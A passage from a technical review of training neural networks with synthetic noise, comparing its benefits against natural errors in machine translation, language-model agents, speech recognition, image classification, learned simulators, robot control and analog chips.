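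Camera noise suits contaminated training unusually well because anyone with the camera can measure the actual error distribution $p$ by photographing a test chart repeatedly. Nobody can measure the reporting errors in epidemic data this way, because an epidemic happens only once.

### Misspelled text

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested programs that translate talks from French, German and Czech into English. They collected real misspellings from Wikipedia corrections and language learners' writing, and misspelled every word in the test text for which they had an example. This changed 40–51% of the words, which is not how often such errors occur naturally.

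The researchers tried training on several kinds of synthetic error, including scrambling the letters of a word and replacing one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. The table shows results for a network that builds its representation of each word from the letters. BLEU measures how closely a translation's word sequences match those of a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training text | French | German | Czech |
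|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17.4 | 14.0 | 10.2 |
| Keyboard typos | 16.9 | 13.9 | 10.2 |
| Scrambled words and keyboard typos | 18.7 | 15.6 | 8.7 |
| Natural misspellings | 36.0 | 34.6 | 21.6 |
| *Clean, tested on clean text* | *42.5* | *34.8* | *26.0* |

Training on synthetic errors worked well against errors of the same kind. Training on keyboard typos raised the French score on such typos from 8.3 to 38.9. But it did not help with natural misspellings, and even training on a mixture of scrambled words and typos closed only 7–8% of the gap between training on clean text and training on natural errors in French and German.

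The row for natural misspellings overstates how much real data can help, because Belinkov and Bisk drew the training and test errors from the same list. In German, that list covered only 1,344 words, with about 2.5 misspellings each. The network could learn these misspellings as vocabulary, and its scores suggest that it did. It scored 34.6 on misspelled German and only 25.8 on correct German, probably because the correct spellings of the listed words never appeared in its training text.

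In a sample of about 40 of the German errors, roughly a third came from spelling by sound, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third were missing letters, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren". Synthetic training failed because its errors included neither type and never changed the length of a word.

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, got a much better result on the same translation task. During training, they left 60% of words unchanged and gave each of four errors a 10% chance: deleting a letter, inserting one, replacing one with a random letter, or swapping two neighbouring letters. They drew new errors on every pass through the data. The next table shows BLEU scores on test text with as many natural misspellings as the lists allowed.

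| Language | Words misspelled | Clean training | Synthetic errors | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 39% | 12.5 | 23.3 | 50% |
| French | 54% | 11.5 | 19.4 | 28% |
| Czech | 25% | 16.6 | 18.9 | 21% |

On clean text, the scores changed by less than one point in either direction.

Unlike Karpukhin and colleagues, Belinkov and Bisk corrupted nearly every word they could, used one fixed set of errors, and had an older type of network. But Karpukhin and colleagues also compared error types within their own set-up. When they left deletions out of the German mixture, the score dropped from 23.3 to 15.0, which preserved less than a quarter of the original improvement. Leaving out insertions lowered the score to 18.8, and leaving out swaps made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that deletions and insertions matter because they change the distances between letters,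 so the network has to stop relying on exact positions.

The error types also interact. Training with random replacements alone slightly lowered the German score, but removing them from the mixture also lowered it, by 3.1 points. For the networks trained on one type, only 10% of the training words were corrupted instead of 40%, so these experiments do not fully separate the effect of the type of error from that of the amount.

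The benefit depends on how many errors the text contains. When 10% of German words were misspelled, training on synthetic errors added 3.4 points, but when 2.4% were misspelled, it added only 0.2. On text with few errors, the small loss on correct words can cancel the gain.

Training on synthetic typos did not help with translating social media posts, where errors occur in their natural places and at their natural rate. On Reddit posts, the score fell from 21.1 to 20.6 in one direction between English and French, and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 in the other. These posts are hard to translate partly because they contain new words, emoticons, unusual grammar and abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique", which a few random letter changes would almost never produce. Misspellings are not especially common in them. *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) instead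 imitated the kinds of noise typical of social media, and recovered part of the lost accuracy.

An alternative is to correct the input with a spell checker, without changing the translator. When Belinkov and Bisk ran misspelled text through Google's spell checker before translating it with Google Translate, the score rose from 16.7 to 21.4 in French and from 18.6 to 25.0 in German. Without misspellings, the scores were 43.3 and 38.7. In Czech, the spell checker made the translation slightly worse, because it often had many possible corrections to choose from.

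### Language-model agents with faulty tools

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to language models that act as agents, which talk to a user and call software tools to complete a task. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, they trained agents by reinforcement learning, where the model attempts a task many times and learns from which attempts succeed. In some attempts, another language model made the simulated user vague, inconsistent or long-winded, or made tools fail, cut off their answers, return false information or add irrelevant details. The task stayed the same, just as the target does in contaminated training.

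At first, all attempts were clean. When the success rate under noise came within five percentage points of the clean one, the program made the disturbances harder and applied them to more attempts, up to half of the total. The table shows success rates averaged over six areas, including retail, air travel and food delivery, and compares them with those of GSPO, the same reinforcement learning method without noise.

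| Model and training | Clean test | Noisy test |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, without noise | 28.6% | 22.1% |
| 8 billion parameters, with noise | 29.9% | 25.9% |
| 32 billion parameters, without noise | 35.9% | 27.5% |
| 32 billion parameters, with noise | 37.7% | 32.1% |

Training with noise improved both results, and the improvement was larger on the noisy test. The improvement depended on the mix of clean and noisy attempts. On food delivery tasks with noise, the smaller model succeeded 21.5% of the time after the full procedure, 16.0% after training without noise, and 13.3% when every training attempt was noisy. Similarly, small image classifiers did worse with noise in every epoch than with noise in half of them.

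Chen and colleagues' test, AgentNoiseBench, also uses synthetic disturbances, although they describe it as measuring performance under real-world noise. The disturbances fall into the same two broad families as the training noise: user behaviour and tool faults. Eight of the paper's twelve authors also helped write the benchmark. The test uses separately designed tasks and a different language model to play the user, but it is still closer to a controlled corruption experiment than to a test on natural errors. It does not show how such agents would cope with real customers and real software failures, and Chen and colleagues name broader real-world tests as future work.

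### Speech in noisy places

Speech researchers have compared simulated and real errors more directly than most. *The CHiME challenges*, by Barker, Marxer and colleagues, describes the history of a series of competitions in recognising speech in everyday noise, which began in 2011. For the third competition, twelve people on buses, in cafés, in pedestrian areas and beside streets read newspaper sentences aloud into a tablet with six microphones. The organisers also made simulated recordings by mixing clean studio speech with background noise recorded in the same kinds of places, so the voices and the noise were real and only the mixing was artificial.

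Vincent, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *An analysis of environment, microphone and data simulation mismatches*, reviewed the results and added experiments of their own. (This is not the Vincent who worked on denoising autoencoders.) In one entry to the competition, removing the real recordings from the training data and keeping only the simulated ones raised the speech recogniser's word error rate on the real test recordings by just 4% in relative terms, for example from 20% to 20.8%. Vincent and colleagues attribute most of this increase to the smaller amount of training data.

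Simulated data were less reliable for testing. A standard recogniser got 33.4% of the words wrong in the real test recordings and 21.5% in the simulated ones, mainly because the test speakers spoke less clearly in noisy places than in a studio. Adding noise to a studio recording cannot reproduce that change in speech.

Simulations could also rank methods in the wrong order. Beamforming combines the signals from several microphones to emphasise sound from the speaker's direction. The table shows word error rates for two versions of beamforming. Neither version itself learns from training data.

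| Processing | Simulated recordings | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 18.7% |
| Adaptive beamforming (MVDR) | 10.8% | 18.2% |
| Delay-and-sum beamforming | 14.5% | 12.4% |

The adaptive method minimises all sound except what arrives from the speaker's direction. In a real café, speech bounces off tables and walls, which shifts its apparent direction, so the method cancels part of the speech along with the noise. The simpler delay-and-sum method tolerates small errors in direction. The simulation contained realistic noise but no echoes, which made the adaptive method look far better than it was.

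Measuring the echoes removes much of this problem. *Realistic multi-microphone data simulation for distant speech recognition* (2017) describes a test in which four people read sentences in an apartment and then repeated them in a studio. The researchers measured how sound travels from each speaking position in the apartment to the microphones, and used these measurements to simulate the apartment recordings from the studio ones. Word error rates on the real and simulated versions differed by only 1 to 2.5 percentage points, including after delay-and-sum beamforming.

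Simulated training data gave mixed results for networks that clean up speech before recognition. One competition entry used such a network, trained only on simulated recordings, to guide a beamformer. This halved the word error rate on real test recordings, from 33.2% to 16.5%. Randomly varying the noise level to create more training data lowered it further, to 15.9%. For another type of network, adding simulated recordings to real training data raised the word error rate from 22.2% to 26.3%.

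Much of that increase came from a difference in the targets. Speech recorded on a bus has no clean version, so the researchers estimated one using a microphone close to the speaker's mouth, and some noise remained. The simulated recordings had perfectly clean targets. When Vincent and colleagues estimated the targets for the simulated recordings in the same imperfect way, the word error rate fell from 26.3% to 23.9%. Synthetic errors that sound realistic can therefore still cause problems if their targets differ from those for real data.

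Vincent and colleagues also trained recognisers on data from three of the four places. In the place left out, the word error rate was 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than with the same amount of data from all four. The increase was largest for the bus, where the noise is mostly below 400 hertz, while the noise of a pedestrian area spreads over a much wider range and changes faster. Training on only one place could raise the error rate much more. A recogniser trained on data from the bus got 33.3% of words wrong in the café, compared with 23.2% for one trained on data from the café.

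A small amount of real data can still help. In *On monoaural speech enhancement for automatic recognition of real noisy speech* (2022), a network trained on the official simulated recordings did not match real conditions well, although the simulation used noise from matching locations. The researchers then added noise to already noisy recordings and trained the network to separate the mixtures, which requires no clean targets. Adding about three hours of real noisy speech to the training data lowered the word error rate from 21.2% to 17.2%.

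### New photographs of familiar objects

In speech recognition, the errors that arose naturally were still noise. The inputs to image classifiers can also change in ways that are hard to describe as an added error. Photographers choose different subjects, angles and backgrounds, and a new collection of pictures can differ from the old one in ways nobody has listed.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. They compared natural tests with synthetic ones, which included 38 kinds of image corruption. One natural test was ImageNetV2, which co-author Benjamin Recht and colleagues had earlier built by repeating the process used to collect the original ImageNet test photographs. Others used ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes, and neighbouring video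 frames that people see as almost identical.

They pointed out that a classifier may do better on a new test simply because it is a better classifier. They therefore defined effective robustness as

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new one, and $\beta$ is the accuracy on the new test expected from the standard accuracy, estimated from 78 classifiers with no special training for robustness. The standard accuracy of these classifiers predicted their accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly.

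Suppose ordinary classifiers with 80% accuracy on the standard test usually reach 70% on the new one, and those with 90% usually reach 82%. A classifier that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the new one then has an effective robustness of +5 points. One that scores 90% and 76% has an effective robustness of −6 points, even though its accuracy on the new test is one point higher.

A method can lower both accuracies and still end up above the expected line, so positive effective robustness alone does not make it useful. Taori and colleagues therefore also measured relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the new test compared with the same network without the method. On one set of video frames, adversarial training gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but it lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks on the most difficult frames by 8.5 points.

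Across classifiers with special training or extra data, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation. For adversarial perturbations, the correlation was −0.05. Training on much larger data sets was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, and its effect was small and inconsistent. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points, but one network trained on about 300 times as many images as usual gained nothing.

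These correlations are weaker evidence against synthetic noise than they may appear. Taori and colleagues compared existing classifiers that also differed in architecture, size and training method, so they could not isolate the effect of adding noise. Few classifiers had much effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so there was little variation for any measure to predict. Averaging over many corruptions can also hide a useful one. Robustness to blur and brightness changes correlated more strongly with robustness to new image collections, but classifiers trained on blurred or brightened images showed no substantial gain on those collections, so the correlation was probably not causal.

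Noise training is also unlikely to help on ImageNetV2, because its pictures are ordinary photographs that were not chosen to be noisier than the originals. The low correlation shows that tolerance of corrupted pixels is a poor predictor of tolerance of new scenes, but it is only weak evidence about how a noise-trained network would handle images from a noisy camera.

Work published around the same time found a natural shift where training on synthetic changes did help. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, along with DeepAugment, a method that trains on heavily distorted images. In Taori and colleagues' analysis of these results, DeepAugment combined with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. One adversarially trained network reached 22.7 points and raised accuracy itself by 5.7 points. Training on extra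 data gave up to 29.1 points. A drawing lacks much of a photograph's fine texture, so training that makes a network rely less on texture may help with drawings but not with another set of ordinary photographs.

Wiemann and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer with occasional Gaussian noise, and it improved on both ImageNet-R and clean photographs. Some of the ImageNet-R gain may therefore reflect general improvement rather than effective robustness. To separate the two, we would need to know how accuracy on clean photographs and on ImageNet-R is usually related in similar networks, which the study does not report.

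## Systems that run in a feedback loop: learned simulators, robots and analog chips

In a feedback loop, the network's output affects its next input, which was not the case in most of the tests so far. A network that predicts the weather one hour ahead can produce a day's forecast by repeatedly taking its own output as input, and a robot's motor commands change what its sensors measure next. A small error therefore alters every later input. It can lead to states that are absent from the training data, where the network makes even larger errors. Noise added during training can imitate this drift away from the training data.

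### A two-step example

Suppose a network simulates a rigid box, and let $d$ be the error in the distance between two of its corners. In the training data, $d$ is always zero. The network predicts the next value as

$$d_{t+1}=c\,d_t+0.01 ,$$

where 0.01 is a small prediction error and $c$ is a coefficient that the data leave undetermined. On real data, the error after one step is 0.01 whatever the value of $c$. The second step starts from that error, so the result is $0.01\,(1+c)$, which is 0.015 for $c=0.5$ and 0.04 for $c=3$. After ten steps, the errors are 0.02 and 295. A loss that covers only single steps cannot tell these two networks apart.

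If the program adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to $d$ during training and keeps the target at zero, the expected loss becomes $c^2\sigma^2+0.0001$. This loss is lowest at $c=0$, so the noise determines $c$, which the clean data left undetermined. The shrinkage formula for linear models shows that weak noise has little effect in directions where the data vary. This matters because some errors grow in a chaotic system, and a good simulator has to reproduce that growth.

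### Learned simulators

Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks*, trained a network to simulate water, sand and a sticky material as thousands of moving particles. The network receives each particle's last five velocities and predicts its acceleration. Training covers only single steps, but in use the network produces rollouts, long simulations in which each prediction becomes the next input. The researchers prepared it for its own errors as follows:

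1. The program takes a short stretch of a true trajectory and adds a random error to each of the five velocities. The errors accumulate from one velocity to the next, as in a random walk.
2. It shifts the positions to match the altered velocities.
3. It adjusts the target acceleration so that the next velocity is still the true one.

For example, if a particle's velocity rises from 1.00 to 1.10, its acceleration is 0.10. If noise raises the starting velocity to 1.02, the target acceleration becomes 0.08, so the network learns to undo the error. The noise also displaces the particle, and one acceleration cannot correct both its velocity and its position. Training the network to correct the position instead of the velocity gave worse results.

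Rollouts were most accurate at an intermediate noise strength, but single-step accuracy fell as the noise increased, so a developer who tuned the noise for single-step accuracy would add none. The pattern of the noise also mattered. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues compared accumulating errors with three alternatives: independent errors, one error shared by all five velocities, and an error in the last velocity only. The accumulating errors, which most resemble real drift, gave the best rollouts.

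Developers know the true next state, so they can measure the errors that the training noise needs to imitate. For the sticky material in two dimensions, the typical error in each coordinate was about 0.00005 after one step, in a container about 1 unit wide. Over rollouts of 400 steps, it was about 0.04. The training noise had a scale of 0.0003, several times the one-step error. *Learning Mesh-Based Simulation with Graph Networks* (2020) describes a rule based on this comparison, in which developers measure the one-step error and try noise strengths around it.

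Training on short rollouts instead exposes the network to its own errors. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues note that this takes more computation and, in their experience, may not generalize to long rollouts as well as training with noise does. *Learning rigid-body simulators over implicit shapes for large-scale scenes and vision* (2024) still uses noise to keep rollouts stable.

### Noise and penalties for chaotic systems

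In *Stabilizing Machine Learning Prediction of Dynamics*, Wikner, Harvey and colleagues (2022) compared training noise with explicit penalties, using the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos in space and time, as a test case. Tiny differences grow exponentially in such a system, so no forecast stays accurate for long. But a good model can still reproduce the system's long-run statistics, or "climate".

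They used a reservoir computer, a network that has a memory of past inputs and random internal weights. Training adjusts only the output weights, as in the random-feature models discussed earlier. The table shows how many of 1,000 long forecasts remained stable and how long a typical forecast stayed accurate. It gives that duration in Lyapunov times, where one Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7.

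| Training | Stable forecasts | Accurate for |
|---|---|---|
| No noise or penalty | 0 | 0.05 |
| Penalty on slopes | 0 | 0.25 |
| Penalty on large weights | 565 | 0.71 |
| Penalties on slopes and weights | 1,000 | 2.88 |
| Noise and penalty on weights | 1,000 | 4.24 |
| Multi-step slope penalty and penalty on weights | 1,000 | 4.27 |

Weak noise is equivalent to a slope penalty under the conditions given earlier, but it outperformed the ordinary slope penalty. The ordinary penalty reduces only the network's sensitivity to its current input. Noise in earlier inputs stays in the network's memory, so training with noise also reduces sensitivity to those inputs. Wikner and colleagues used this observation to derive a multi-step penalty, which covers the last four inputs without using random numbers. It performed as well as noise, which suggests that noise helps because it also reduces sensitivity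 to past inputs, not because it is random.

The best noise had a standard deviation of 0.0002, for inputs with a standard deviation of 1. With every method, forecasts stayed accurate longest at settings close to those that made some forecasts unstable. The researchers tuned each method on the forecasts they report and chose a small network to make stability difficult. The table is therefore better evidence for how the methods rank than for how well a larger network would perform.

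Wikner and colleagues stress that their explanation of why noise stabilises the feedback loop is only heuristic. The model is trained without the loop, and good single-step predictions from noisy inputs do not prove that the loop is stable.

### Randomised physics and random forces

Training a robot on real hardware is slow and can damage it, so developers usually train its controller in a simulator. The controller, or policy, is a network that turns sensor readings into motor commands and learns from rewards rather than from a correct target for each input. Developers add disturbances to the simulated physics rather than directly to the network's input, so the disturbances reach the network through its later sensor readings.

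The usual approach is to randomise the simulator's physical parameters, such as masses and friction, at the start of each training episode. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a policy this way to push an object, and it worked about as well on a real robot arm as in simulation.

A simpler method leaves the parameters fixed and applies a small random force at every time step. To see why a force can stand in for a wrong parameter, suppose the simulator uses a mass $m$ but the true mass is $m+\Delta m$. The true acceleration $a$ under a force $F$ satisfies

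$$(m+\Delta m)\,a=F,\qquad\text{or}\qquad m\,a=F-\Delta m\,a .$$

The error in the mass thus acts like an extra force of $-\Delta m\,a$ in the original simulator. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rearrangement to a whole robot. Errors in mass, gravity, ground contact and motor strength combine into an extra torque at each joint. This torque can also represent effects the simulator has no parameter for, such as complicated friction inside a gear.

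But the torque that would reproduce a real fault depends on the robot's motion and often persists, while the random forces are independent from one step to the next. A constant force of 1 newton acting on a mass of 1 kilogram for one second changes its velocity by 1 metre per second. Independent random forces with a standard deviation of 1 newton, drawn 100 times a second, typically change it by only 0.1 metres per second over the same period because they largely cancel out.

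### Success rates on a real arm

*Crossing the Gap* (Valassakis, Ding and Johns, 2020) compared the two methods on a seven-joint robot arm. The arm had to reach a point, push a block to a goal, or tilt a plate so that an object slid to a goal. The table shows success rates on the real arm for policies without memory.

| Training | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 19% | 19% | 0% |
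| Random physical parameters | 62% | 33% | 0% |
| Random forces | 86% | 81% | 14% |
| Random forces, observation noise and delays | 71% | 38% | 0% |

Each figure for reaching and pushing comes from 21 trials, and each figure for sliding comes from seven. Random forces led in reaching by 18 successes to 13, which could be chance, and the 14% in sliding is a single success. The difference in pushing is more convincing. Part of it arose in simulation, where the policy trained with random parameters succeeded only 55% of the time under the same randomisation as in training, while the one trained with random forces always succeeded. Josifovski, Malmir and colleagues (2022) also found, in *Analysis of Randomization Effects on Sim2Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, that too much randomisation can make a task hard to learn at all, although more randomisation helped transfer to their real robot.

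Valassakis and colleagues conclude only that random forces work no worse than random parameters when there is little time for tuning. Choosing distributions for 31 to 67 physical parameters took them days, while choosing 7 to 13 force ranges took hours. More tuning might have reversed the result. Other design choices can matter more than randomisation. Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, transferred walking policies to a real four-legged robot without randomising its dynamics.

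### Delays and persistent bias

A delay is not a force, and a small example shows why random forces do not prepare a policy for it. Suppose a controller measures its deviation $x_t$ from a goal and corrects a fraction $k$ of it at each step, while random forces push it around:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-k\,x_t+\text{noise}.$$

The best choice is $k=1$, however strong the noise is. If the real controller receives each measurement one step late, it subtracts $k\,x_{t-1}$ instead. With $k=1$ and no noise, a deviation of 1 then repeats the sequence 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 forever, and any noise makes the swings grow over time. If training included the delay, the best $k$ would be a little under one half. Training with random forces but no delay therefore produces a correction that is too strong for the delayed system.

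Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization*, argue that random forces partly imitate delays, because a push can make a joint reach its position earlier or later. This changes the joint's response time but does not make the policy act on old measurements. Cha and colleagues randomised delays of up to 10 milliseconds separately for every method they tested. However, including delays does not always improve results. On the real arm, the policy trained with delays and observation noise did worse than the one trained with random forces alone. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that the extra settings needed more tuning.

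Persistent bias has a simpler remedy. In half of their parallel simulations, Campanaro and colleagues added a random torque that stayed constant throughout each training episode, like the shared random offset discussed earlier. In the other half, they redrew the torque during the episode. They then tested a four-legged robot on stairs in a different simulator. When they changed the robot's mass, the combined method's success rate was on average about 53% higher than with redrawn torques alone. It was often close to that of a standard method with extensive parameter randomisation and a learned model of the motors.

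These success rates come from simulation. Campanaro and colleagues also demonstrated the combined method on two kinds of real four-legged robot. One walked over uneven ground with a robot arm on its back, which the training simulator had not included. The demonstrations show that the method can work on real machines, but they don't measure how often it fails.

### A humanoid on a gym mat

Cha and colleagues wanted to add torques that depend on the robot's motion, as real faults do, without having to describe those faults. At the start of each training episode, their program draws random weights for a small neural network, which is never trained and converts the robot's state into extra torques. The same state produces the same torques throughout an episode, but different ones in the next. Half of the parallel simulations have no extra torques, because the policy would otherwise not learn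 to walk properly.

They tested the method on a humanoid robot 1.8 metres tall and weighing about 100 kilograms. In simulation, they added springs to its joints, which none of the policies had encountered in training, and commanded a speed of 0.8 metres per second. Policies trained with random parameters stood still or fell, and those trained with independent random torques moved at 0.06 metres per second. Policies trained with the new method, which uses state-dependent torques, kept the robot walking at 0.36 metres per second, less than half the commanded speed.

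On the real robot, all three methods did about equally well on an ordinary laboratory floor but differed on a soft gym mat 6 centimetres thick. Every policy trained with random parameters fell, while some of those trained with random torques and all of those trained with state-dependent torques crossed the mat. The comparison is slightly unfavourable to random torques, because Cha and colleagues left out the constant offset that Campanaro and colleagues had found useful and varied the motor strength by up to 20% instead.

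The mat is a real physical condition that none of the training simulations included, so this test is stronger evidence than one with simulated faults, though it covers only one surface and one robot. Training with broad disturbances does not always remove the need for an accurate simulator. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a 2018 project in which randomisation alone was not enough for a four-legged robot. The developers first had to improve their model of its motors, and then randomised only what remained uncertain.

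### What feedback can correct

A learned simulator feeds only its own predictions back into itself, so it has no measurements to check them against. A robot's sensors measure the real state at every step, so even a simple controller can limit errors without being able to identify their cause.

Suppose a fault pushes a robot 1 millimetre to the left at every step. If the robot follows a fixed plan without measuring its position, it is 100 millimetres off after 100 steps. If it measures its position and corrects half of the deviation each time, it settles 2 millimetres from its path, where the correction balances the push. The controller needs no estimate of the fault. A network that estimates a simulator's parameters from a single data set can't correct its estimate through feedback in this way, so any error remains.

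Success on a robot is therefore weak evidence that the same noise would make a one-shot estimator accurate. The tasks also differ in what counts as success. A walking robot has to stay upright and keep moving, which many slightly wrong commands can achieve, while the calibration studies required an accurate estimate of the parameter itself.

Feedback corrects only errors that the sensors measure. If the position sensor in the example reads 20 millimetres too far to the left, the controller steers the robot 20 millimetres to the right of its path and holds it there, while the sensor shows no deviation. Feedback also does not help if it arrives too late, as the example with the delay showed.

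### Analog chips

An analog chip computes with physical quantities such as voltage, charge or light instead of digital numbers. This can save a lot of energy, but it adds noise to the calculation. A chip that classifies images has no feedback loop, but errors still pass from layer to layer, as they pass from step to step in a learned simulator, with no sensor readings to correct them. Developers therefore add noise to the network's internal signals during training. As with input noise, how well this works depends on how the training noise compares with the real noise.

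In *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, Klein (2025) reports that training with noise was the most effective of several protective methods, but only when the training noise was consistent with the noise in use. Chips of the same design differ from each other, and their noise changes with temperature. Training on the chip itself exposes the network to the real imperfections, but the hardware is often too slow or too hard to get for this to be practical.

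Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025), in *Variance-Aware Noisy Training*, measured what happens when the noise strength changes after training. They trained image classifiers with Gaussian noise of one fixed strength and tested them at strengths from 0.1 to 3.0. Their score compares a network's accuracy over this range with that of networks trained separately for each strength. A score of 100% means that the single network does as well as the separately trained ones, not that it classifies every image correctly.

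Their remedy is to draw a new noise strength for each training image from a normal distribution with a mean of about $0.45\,\sigma$ and a standard deviation of about $0.4\,\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the strength measured on the chip. In the main comparison, this raised the score from 72.3% to 97.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 38.5% to 89.9% on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs. On CIFAR-10, accuracy at the measured strength stayed about the same.

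With these settings, the average noise variance in training is only about 36% of the variance measured on the chip, and about 8% of the images receive noise stronger than $\sigma$. Yet these networks coped better with changing noise than networks whose training noise matched the measurement exactly. The improvement came from varying the noise strength during training, not from matching the measured average.

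The benefit was small for chips with little noise. At a measured noise strength of 0.1, the CIFAR-10 score rose only from 37.9% to 43.2%, compared with 58.6% to 86.5% at 0.5. Wang and colleagues explain that training for low-noise chips rarely includes strong noise, so the network is still unprepared for the stronger noise in the test range.

They simulated all of this noise rather than running the networks on a chip. The tests varied only the noise's strength, one fixed level at a time, and kept it independent and centred on zero, so they did not cover persistent bias, such as a steady shift in a circuit's output as it warms.
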